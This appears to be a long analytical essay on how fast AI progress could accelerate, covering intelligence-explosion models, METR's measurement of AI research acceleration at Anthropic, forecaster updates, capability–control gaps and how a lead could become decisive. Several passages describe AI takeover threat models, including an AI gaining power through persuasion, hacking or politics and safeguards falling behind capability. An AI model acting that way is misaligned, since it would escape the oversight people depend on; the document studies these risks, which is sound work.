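Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much AI progress could accelerate once AI research is automated. Their model depends on the initial boost from automated research, the returns to further research, the loss of efficiency when many researchers work in parallel, and how far software is from its limits. They give about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates,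 in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in its specific numbers. Even so, the two probabilities together suggest that a large acceleration is more likely than not once AI has automated AI research, but that the most extreme version probably won't happen. The second estimate could be reassuring, though most institutions would already find it hard to keep up with three years of progress in one year.

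Even if software progress stalls, other feedback loops could still accelerate AI progress. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish feedback through software, chip design and chip production. The last two need laboratories and factories, so they might start more gradually, but Davidson and colleagues think they could also become very fast. They estimate that each loop could increase effective compute by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits, whereas Vinding's engines could at most double in efficiency a couple of times. An estimate so far beyond current technology is speculative, but if it is even roughly right, the acceleration would change the world long before physical limits stopped it.

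The likely effects go beyond AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments would then have to make many important decisions in quick succession, some hard to reverse.

### The case for slow growth

Thorstad warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue indefinitely. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100. In Bostrom's model of takeoff, intelligence similarly doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. Such a model holds only if favourable conditions last through many doublings.

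Chalmers supports his growth assumption with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but helped invent the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, can't show that the same returns will continue. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so intelligence and the ability to design it are not the same thing.

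Thorstad's main empirical argument is that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. He thinks the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so it would affect AI researchers as much as human ones.

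These examples show that b is positive in the equation for e, but they leave out a. A better AI system could help to build its successor, which a new drug can't do. Thorstad's computing example is closer to the AI case. Chip capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research became 18 times less productive. Over about 21 doublings, that means each took roughly 14% more research effort than the last. If AI systems were doing the research, each doubling of chip capacity could let twice as many of them run. That would more than make up for the extra 14% of effort, unless the systems mostly got in one another's way.

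Thorstad is right that even slowly falling productivity becomes severe when it compounds over many cycles, but the number of automated researchers would compound too, and by this calculation it would grow faster than productivity falls. Declining returns would therefore make takeoff slow only in combination with limits that extra researchers cannot relieve, such as the time needed to build chip factories.

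Bottlenecks provide that second element. Thorstad borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, the whole process speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k).

When s is 0.9, making that part of the work ten times faster makes the whole about 5.3 times faster. Making it a thousand times faster makes the whole about 9.9 times faster. No value of k can make the whole more than ten times faster, because the remaining tenth of the work still runs at human speed.

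This is a strong objection to a takeoff lasting hours, but a weaker one to a takeoff lasting a year or two, since a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of research into a year. Thorstad suggests that a single bottleneck could halt an intelligence explosion, but in this formula a bottleneck limits how fast research can go, and the limit depends on the share of the work that AI can't speed up. Researchers would also try to reduce that share, for example by simulating some experiments instead of running them.

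Hardware has stricter limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, heat restricts how much power a chip can use, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. Better AI might shorten the time it takes to build a plant, but it is hard to imagine it making mining, construction and power generation thousands of times faster overnight. Slow growth in computing power is therefore a good reason to expect a slower takeoff, provided that software gains on existing chips run out early.

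Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. He cites a review by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covers chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. This argument depends on how performance is measured. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a system would be at AI research, which is the quantity required for a growth model.

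The strongest point in Thorstad's favour is that his opponents have to estimate several uncertain quantities and hope that all of them stay favourable to their case. But he is arguing against a rise of several orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. He grants that diminishing returns may be no great obstacle to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A gradualist who cites him for reassurance must therefore also argue that a modest advance past human level would be safe.

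### The dispute over economic output

Christiano defines a slow takeoff in terms of world output because it is a broad measure that often moves with military and technological power. Davidson finds that each doubling of output between 1100 and 1913 was two to three times as fast as the one before, and that every doubling since 1913 has been less than twice as fast as the one before. During an AI takeoff, he expects one or two doublings to be three or four times as fast as the previous one, and he puts the chance of a doubling more than eight times as fast at over 20%. Smooth progress in AI could therefore produce a jump in economic growth with no recent precedent.

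*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises the related problem that AI may be too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it dominates. Christiano replied with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | World output | Growth since the previous year |
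|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output almost doubles in the first four years and doubles again in the fifth. If human output also grows a little, this meets Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. The economy would look fairly normal in year 1 but grow at an unheard-of rate two years later. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, the curve would be just as smooth, but the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was an eighth of human output, and no four-year doubling would come before it.

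Christiano thinks real progress would be slower than this model implies, because people and AI systems will be more productive together than apart, computers will take time to build, and investment can't keep growing at its current pace. But a much larger share of AI systems than of people might work on AI research, so progress could speed up when AI matched the output of millions of people, long before it matched billions. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with nearly all of it on cases that narrowly meet his definition.

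The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to using output at all. He thinks the important date is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that this could come before growth accelerates. He notes that European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but growth in world output did not pick up much until about 1850. An AI system might similarly gain power through persuasion, hacking or politics while most firms were still working out how to use it. Christiano was not persuaded, and replied that AI products have much shorter development cycles than older technologies, so they could boost the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared.

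Kokotajlo is right that the two events need not coincide, though a historical analogy can't show which will come first. Output can also stay low for reasons unrelated to what AI can do. In Davidson's growth model, if machines, buildings and technology stayed fixed, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold. If AI makes half of what people buy ten times cheaper, their total bill falls by 45%, and if it makes that half ten thousand times cheaper, the bill falls by just under 50%. The second AI is far more capable, but the difference would barely appear in economic statistics.

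Davidson accepts that output lags behind capability and that dangerous abilities may appear before their economic effects. He therefore puts more emphasis on the share of tasks AI could automate and on how many human-level systems the available computers could run. These quantities are more relevant to concerns about takeoff, but he concedes that most of them cannot yet be measured straightforwardly.

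## Measurements of the pace of AI progress

By late 2026, AI companies were using their own models heavily in research, so measurements could begin to show whether the feedback loop in the growth models had sped up progress. Most tests are poorly suited to this. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 essay, describes how models soon get nearly everything right on a new test, researchers write a harder one, and nobody can join the two sets of scores into one trend.

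Scores on a single test can also jump without much broader progress. Reading comprehension scores rose rapidly after 2016, which nobody could have predicted from the earlier trend in speech recognition. By 2018, language models beat people on one such test, yet they were still useless for most tasks. Two newer measures are meant to put many tests and many generations of models on one scale.

### How long a task AI can finish

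METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its researchers combined three sets of tasks, mostly software work. The easiest set has 66 single steps that take a developer between one and thirty seconds. The hardest has research problems on which most experts make progress if they have eight hours. METR estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, ran the models on the tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results:

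P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. This horizon measures how long the task takes a person, and the model may take much less time.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.58, so each doubling in a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven seconds, though this figure extrapolates well beyond what the data can support. Still, it explains why a horizon of several hours doesn't mean that anyone can hand over several hours of work without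 checking it.

METR's figures for leading models rise steeply. The first four come from its revised task set of January 2026 and predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
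| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The rate of growth has gone up. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, puts it at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (a doubling every 7.6 months). METR's own fit to models since 2024 gave a doubling every 89 days, or about seventeenfold a year. The disagreement is a reason to be cautious about short trends, which depend heavily on which models they include.

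The same post expected the faster growth to end in 2026 or 2027. Much of it came from reinforcement learning, which took up a small share of computing budgets at first, so companies could multiply their spending on it quickly until that share became large. If this explanation is right, capabilities rose faster because companies rapidly increased one input, without a break in the relation between inputs and capability.

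The measure is now nearing its upper limit. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. On 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged that public models were improving fast at work relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure.

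Even if the horizon were measured perfectly, its implications would be uncertain. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used it to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, name two large weaknesses of this method. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to the predicted point, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can greatly change the forecast.

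### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness α. The expected score is

s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores together. Two models can be placed on the same scale even if they were scored on different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. Epoch fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

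On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later calculation, with data up to September 2026, put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. So on this index, progress sped up once, in 2024, and was fairly steady afterwards, including in the months when companies said AI was transforming their own research.

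As with chess ratings, a straight line on this index means exponential growth in the odds of success, so a steady climb is not slow progress in the ordinary sense. The same progress can appear as a straight line on Epoch's chart and as a time horizon that keeps doubling. A change in the index's slope is easier to interpret than the slope itself, because it compares progress with earlier progress in the same units.

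### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Public measures cover only models that companies have released or let outsiders test. The best evidence from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

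The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The annual gain went from about 15 points to about 29, according to a METR chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. The size of the acceleration depends on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
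|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was set too low.

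At about double the earlier pace, one year brings roughly two years' worth of progress. By the method AI Impacts used for ships and explosives, that is a jump of one year, far below the ten years AI Impacts required for a substantial discontinuity. Anthropic's progress therefore remained continuous by that standard while its pace about doubled, so the first of the argument's two inferences can fail without a visible break in the trend.

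METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and AI's contribution grew later. If the 80% figure is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level, out of a total increase to 1.9 times.

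AI sped up the research mainly by assisting people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". Anthropic was therefore some way from having AI that could design its successors unaided. METR still estimated that the company's pace had doubled, so anyone who waited for full autonomy before looking for a feedback loop would miss its early part.

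METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration, and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would prevent further progress within twelve months. This matters because gradualists rely on bottlenecks more than on anything else. But METR changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as more data came in, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion. Twelve months is also too short to cover slower constraints, such as the time needed to build power plants and chip factories.

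### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions depended on the missing material. METR says that what it saw but cannot describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and some key intermediate measures. It concludes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

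Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show competitors how to go faster. The safety argument is plausible, since helping competitors accelerate their research would shorten the time everyone has to prepare. It also coincides with the company's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

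The parts that remain public support the claim that scores rose faster much better than the claim that AI was the reason. Anyone can see the range of estimates for the first claim and argue about the method, but most of the evidence for the 80% figure is not public.

METR disclosed further problems with the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies later if it criticises redactions. These problems show how much the arrangement depends on the goodwill of the company being examined, though they don't suggest that the main estimate is wrong.

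### Why public models show less

Outsiders had some reason to doubt that the pace had changed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz grants that public models alone could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged pace. With only a few data points after the step, it is about equally plausible that the company built one unusually good model and then returned to its old pace, or that the pace has permanently increased.

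Later models can separate the two. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw data on three unreleased Anthropic models whose training finished between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks their scores rule out the single step. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including the newer models.

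Anthropic's public statements had also lagged behind its data. In August 2026, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

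The difference mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold based on it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Progress that looks smooth in a company's internal data can still surprise everyone outside the company.

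### How much faster the researchers must be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that the result is more dramatic than it sounds, because doubling the overall pace requires a much larger boost to the researchers.

First, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to carry the whole acceleration. Write c for the growth rate of compute and s for that of algorithms. To double the total, algorithms must improve

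k = 2 + c/s

times as fast as before. If the two used to contribute equally, k is 3, and if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute, k is 2.5. Cotra gives the same range, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

Second, finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. Suppose the two matter equally, so that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to rise by a factor of k², which is between four and nine, to make progress k times faster.

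Third, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra arrives at a rough figure of ten, meaning that each researcher would live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help far more than hiring ten times as many people.

She notes that Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of about twelve times from the best internal model. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the numbers came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times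 as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A gradualist can reply using her own formula. Raising the pace from double to four times the old rate would require algorithms to improve seven times as fast as they originally did, again assuming equal contributions. Labour would then have to rise by a factor of 49, compared with 9 for the first doubling. Each doubling of the pace therefore requires several times as much labour as the last, unless computing power for experiments grows too. But this reply assumes that labour grows slowly, and AI labour can grow by much more than the roughly fivefold increase from 9 to 49 when models improve and run on more chips.

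### Short tasks in real offices

The technologist Ramez Naam, some of whose arguments Vinding uses, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the standard charts are misleading. He compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. He finds that AI completes far shorter tasks there than forecasts based on METR's horizon would suggest. The gap is widening, because the task length OpenAI measured internally at 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

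His explanation is that a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Real work has vague goals, and part of the job may be to find out what somebody wants. Testing only tasks that are easy to mark would exaggerate models' ability, and would also exaggerate its growth if models improve fastest on those tasks. METR lists AECI's focus on checkable tasks as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, and says the link between its result and broader abilities is uncertain.

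Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparably detailed data. His findings and METR's can therefore both be right. A model that reliably finishes only short tasks could still double the pace of research if people give it hundreds of them a day, and METR reports that the speed-up came mainly from this kind of help. Naam's evidence casts much more doubt on forecasts of the next step, in which AI systems do months of research without supervision. Extending the time-horizon curve to that point assumes that models will handle long, messy projects as well as they now handle long, tidy ones.

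AECI also has weaknesses. Outsiders can't examine Anthropic's internal scores, and the benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so small differences on the few remaining hard tests can move the index. Anthropic's rate of improvement between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. The index could also understate the acceleration. METR notes that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

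METR's estimate applies to one company, and evidence about others is thin. *2027*, a post by the anonymous blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin described the company in October as "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". It also claims that OpenAI gave a November model its "High" rating for self-improvement. Executives' remarks and an unconfirmed blog post can't replace a measurement.

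### Forecasters change their minds

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project said that its forecasts had hardly changed. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. They mean roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, had previously seen an even chance of one arriving before 2029. Eli Lifland's median had been around 2030.

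The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then runs out of control. The group calculated that a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI puts the world five months ahead of that scenario. It warned that it had written the update quickly and might have made modelling errors, though it doubted that any would change the broad conclusion. Its forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI capable of automating all white-collar work will exist before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

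Mowshowitz is less sure, and in a later post on thezvi he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small differences in the rate of acceleration can dramatically change the date an exponential projection gives. He also asks why so many forecasters needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. The complaint is reasonable, though the companies' claims carried less weight before somebody else had looked at the data.

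These revisions are not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project says that METR's assessment influenced it more than any other source, and Cotra's argument starts from the same number. If the true acceleration is 1.3 times, or if AI caused much less of it than METR guesses, most of the new forecasts are too early. The strong reaction does show that people who had spent years modelling AI progress didn't expect this. Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration on this scale at about 4%, and Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI's effect on AI research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

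Christiano's reaction is the most relevant because he has long been the best-known advocate of continuous progress. In November 2026, he gave three days of talks on the state of AI and recorded an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By thezvi's account, he predicted very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until methods for controlling and securing AI are much better.

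Christiano's position is consistent with continuity. His view always allowed the intervals between doublings to shrink, and he had already put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% to 50%. In November he added a judgment about the date. Christiano himself does not find his slow-takeoff view reassuring.

### Slow adoption outside the laboratories

Another reason for reassurance is that inventing a capable AI system and changing the world with it are separate processes, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and diffusion, which is the spread of those products through the economy. They expect diffusion to take decades because people, firms and laws change slowly, especially where mistakes can be fatal. A 2024 survey they cite found that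 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Spending since then suggests faster adoption. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption because a few heavy users can account for much of it, but firms rarely multiply their spending on tools they don't use.

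The acceleration in revenue may come partly from adding together companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company started with 90% of sales and grew 3.5-fold every year, while the other started with 10% and grew tenfold, total sales would grow 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changed. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep its pace once it makes up most of the total.

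Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that hospitals, courts and power companies will adopt AI slowly, which gives those institutions time to adjust. Slow adoption offers less protection against a feedback loop in AI research, because a developer can immediately use a new model to help build the next one, without having to sell it or retrain customers. Anthropic's staff, for example, were using models that nobody outside the company could buy. Research could therefore speed up considerably while most of the economy was still deciding how to use the previous year's products.

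## Arguments that small steps can add up to a new danger

A slow takeoff would give people more time, but it wouldn't establish line 3 of the reassuring argument, that advanced AI will bring no new kind of risk. The usual reasoning for line 3 is that each AI system will be only slightly more capable than the last, so people who coped with one will cope with the next. Repeated at every step, this reasoning implies that people will cope with systems vastly more capable than any that exist.

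Philosophers know this form of reasoning from the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand from a heap always seems to leave a heap, but removing enough grains doesn't. Derek Parfit gave a moral version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a thousand torturers each turn up the current on a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together cause agony. Risk from AI could build up in a similar way. If each new system were 5% more dangerous than the last, few people would notice the difference, but after fifty systems the danger would be more than eleven times as high.

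A series of harmless steps adds up to a harmless total if two conditions hold. Harm must grow roughly in proportion to capability, so that a small gain in capability can't cause a large increase in harm, and safeguards must improve at least as fast as capability. Jet engines, LeCun's example, meet both conditions fairly well. A slightly larger airliner can kill slightly more people, and after a crash, investigators have time to find the fault while the rest of society functions normally. Whether AI meets the conditions depends on how people use it and how well they control it, which the continuity thesis doesn't address.

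### Safeguards that fall behind

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe failures of the second condition as a capability–control gap. This gap is the capabilities of AI systems that could have serious effects, minus the ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems. It widens if capability rises faster than control on the same scale, even when both rise smoothly.

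A ratio is easier to calculate with than a difference. Suppose that safeguards are now strong enough for systems m times as capable as today's. If capability grows by a fraction c each year and safeguards by a fraction s, the margin disappears after

t = ln m ÷ ln((1 + c) ÷ (1 + s)) years.

The table starts from a twofold margin. The growth rates are invented for illustration.

| Capability growth per year | Safeguard growth per year | Margin gone after |
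|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 6.1 years |
| 96% | 25% | 1.5 years |
| 96% | 56% | 3.1 years |
| 96% | 96% | never |

No row contains a jump. The second row doubles the pace of capability, since 96% growth in one year equals two years of growth at 40%. This cuts the time available to a quarter, because that time depends on how much faster capability grows than safeguards. In the third row, the pace of safeguards doubles as well, but the margin still runs out in half the time it takes in the first row. A tenfold margin at the start would last about 20 years at the first row's rates and about five at the second's.

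At the first row's rates, the ratio of safeguards to capability also falls from the first day, while the surplus of safeguards over capability grows for about two and a half years and then shrinks to zero in less than four more. A regulator who tracked the surplus could honestly report early on that safety was improving.

New versions can also come into use faster than they can be assessed. If a company puts a significant new version into use every three months and a proper assessment takes six, two newer versions will be in use by the time the first assessment is finished. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this isn't necessarily dangerous, because existing restrictions may already cover the changes and the company can delay a release.

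They are similarly cautious about the gap between capability and control, which can't yet be measured because the two have no common scale. A gap may widen for years while staying within a safe margin, or remain constant and have been unsafe all along. Faster AI research could also improve the safeguards. They conclude that even a large acceleration does not by itself establish an existential danger, meaning a danger of human extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent loss of control over the future. Establishing one would require explaining how the new capabilities cause harm and why people could neither stop it nor recover.

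The caution is justified, and it applies to both sides. To argue from METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic to a catastrophe, a pessimist has to describe the steps between. Gradualists who infer safety from a smooth curve also need to show that safeguards are keeping up.

### Thresholds on a smooth curve

The first condition, that harm grows in proportion to capability, fails wherever there is a threshold effect, a large change in outcome from a small change in capability. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate this with a smooth formula for how much danger several factors produce together. A version with two factors is

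danger score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)), where u = b₀ + b₁x + b₂y + b₁₂xy.

Let x be a system's access to outside computer networks and y its freedom to act without approval, each running from 0 to 1. Suppose b₀ is −6, b₁ and b₂ are 2, and b₁₂, which measures how much the two factors reinforce each other, is 6. The score is then 0.002 with neither factor, 0.018 with either one alone, and 0.98 with both. A company that tested each change separately would find two tiny increases and might approve both. No one has fitted the formula or these numbers to data, but they illustrate how the fallacy could arise in an ordinary approval process.

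In *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 essay, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit distinguished real discontinuities in AI progress (cliffs) from very rapid but continuous progress (steep slopes). The two look alike from a distance, but a slope has intermediate systems, such as one that is fairly general but still bad at deceiving people, and developers can notice that the slope is getting steeper and stop. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay about Davidson's growth model, makes the less reassuring point that a continuous slope can still be dangerously steep, as the face of Mount Everest would be for a skier.

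In the discussion under Kulveit's essay, one reader argued that thresholds matter even when progress is gradual. At some point in a slow takeoff, an AI system becomes able to kill everyone if it is out of control. That system differs in an important way from the previous day's version, which lacked this ability, even if their test scores are similar. Developers also can't safely let a system try such an action in testing, so its first real opportunity would come after release.

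Kulveit replied that people should aim for a path on which no single AI system ever has that much power. He compared this to property, since an economy can grow enormously without anyone owning everything. The reader doubted that defences would keep up. People would need to protect nuclear weapons, power grids, public health and other things before an uncontrolled system could attack them, and the defenders would have to obey laws and would hesitate to give their own AI systems access to military computers. If there were ten such defences, each with an independent 95% chance of being ready in time, the chance that all ten would be ready is about 60%. The defences aren't fully independent, and the reader accepted that one failure might be survivable. Kulveit's aim still seems sensible, but people would have to work to keep power divided even if progress were smooth.

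Another reader suggested that gradual change is as bad as a sudden jump if it happens faster than people can observe it, decide what to do and act.

### How a lead becomes an advantage

Gradualists often expect that no single project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because its rivals will always be close behind. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, replied that a project can be close behind in time and far behind in power. If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months is worth a factor of

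2^(L/T).

An eight-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.6 times as capable as a rival's when capability doubles every year, and 4 times as capable when it doubles every four months. The gap can widen this way without the leader jumping ahead at any point.

Kokotajlo argued from military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a pilot could keep shooting down planes thirty years older than his own before running out of ammunition. He inferred that a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several points in the past three centuries. If AI makes technology advance ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead might be enough. If it advances a hundred times faster, about four months might be enough. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take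 over, even in a gradual takeoff.

A technological lead of decades does not always bring political control. The United States had such a lead over its opponents in Afghanistan after 2001 and still failed to achieve its political aims there. Governing a country is a different task from destroying an army. AI could make governing easier too, though, if it supplied administrators and police as well as weapons.

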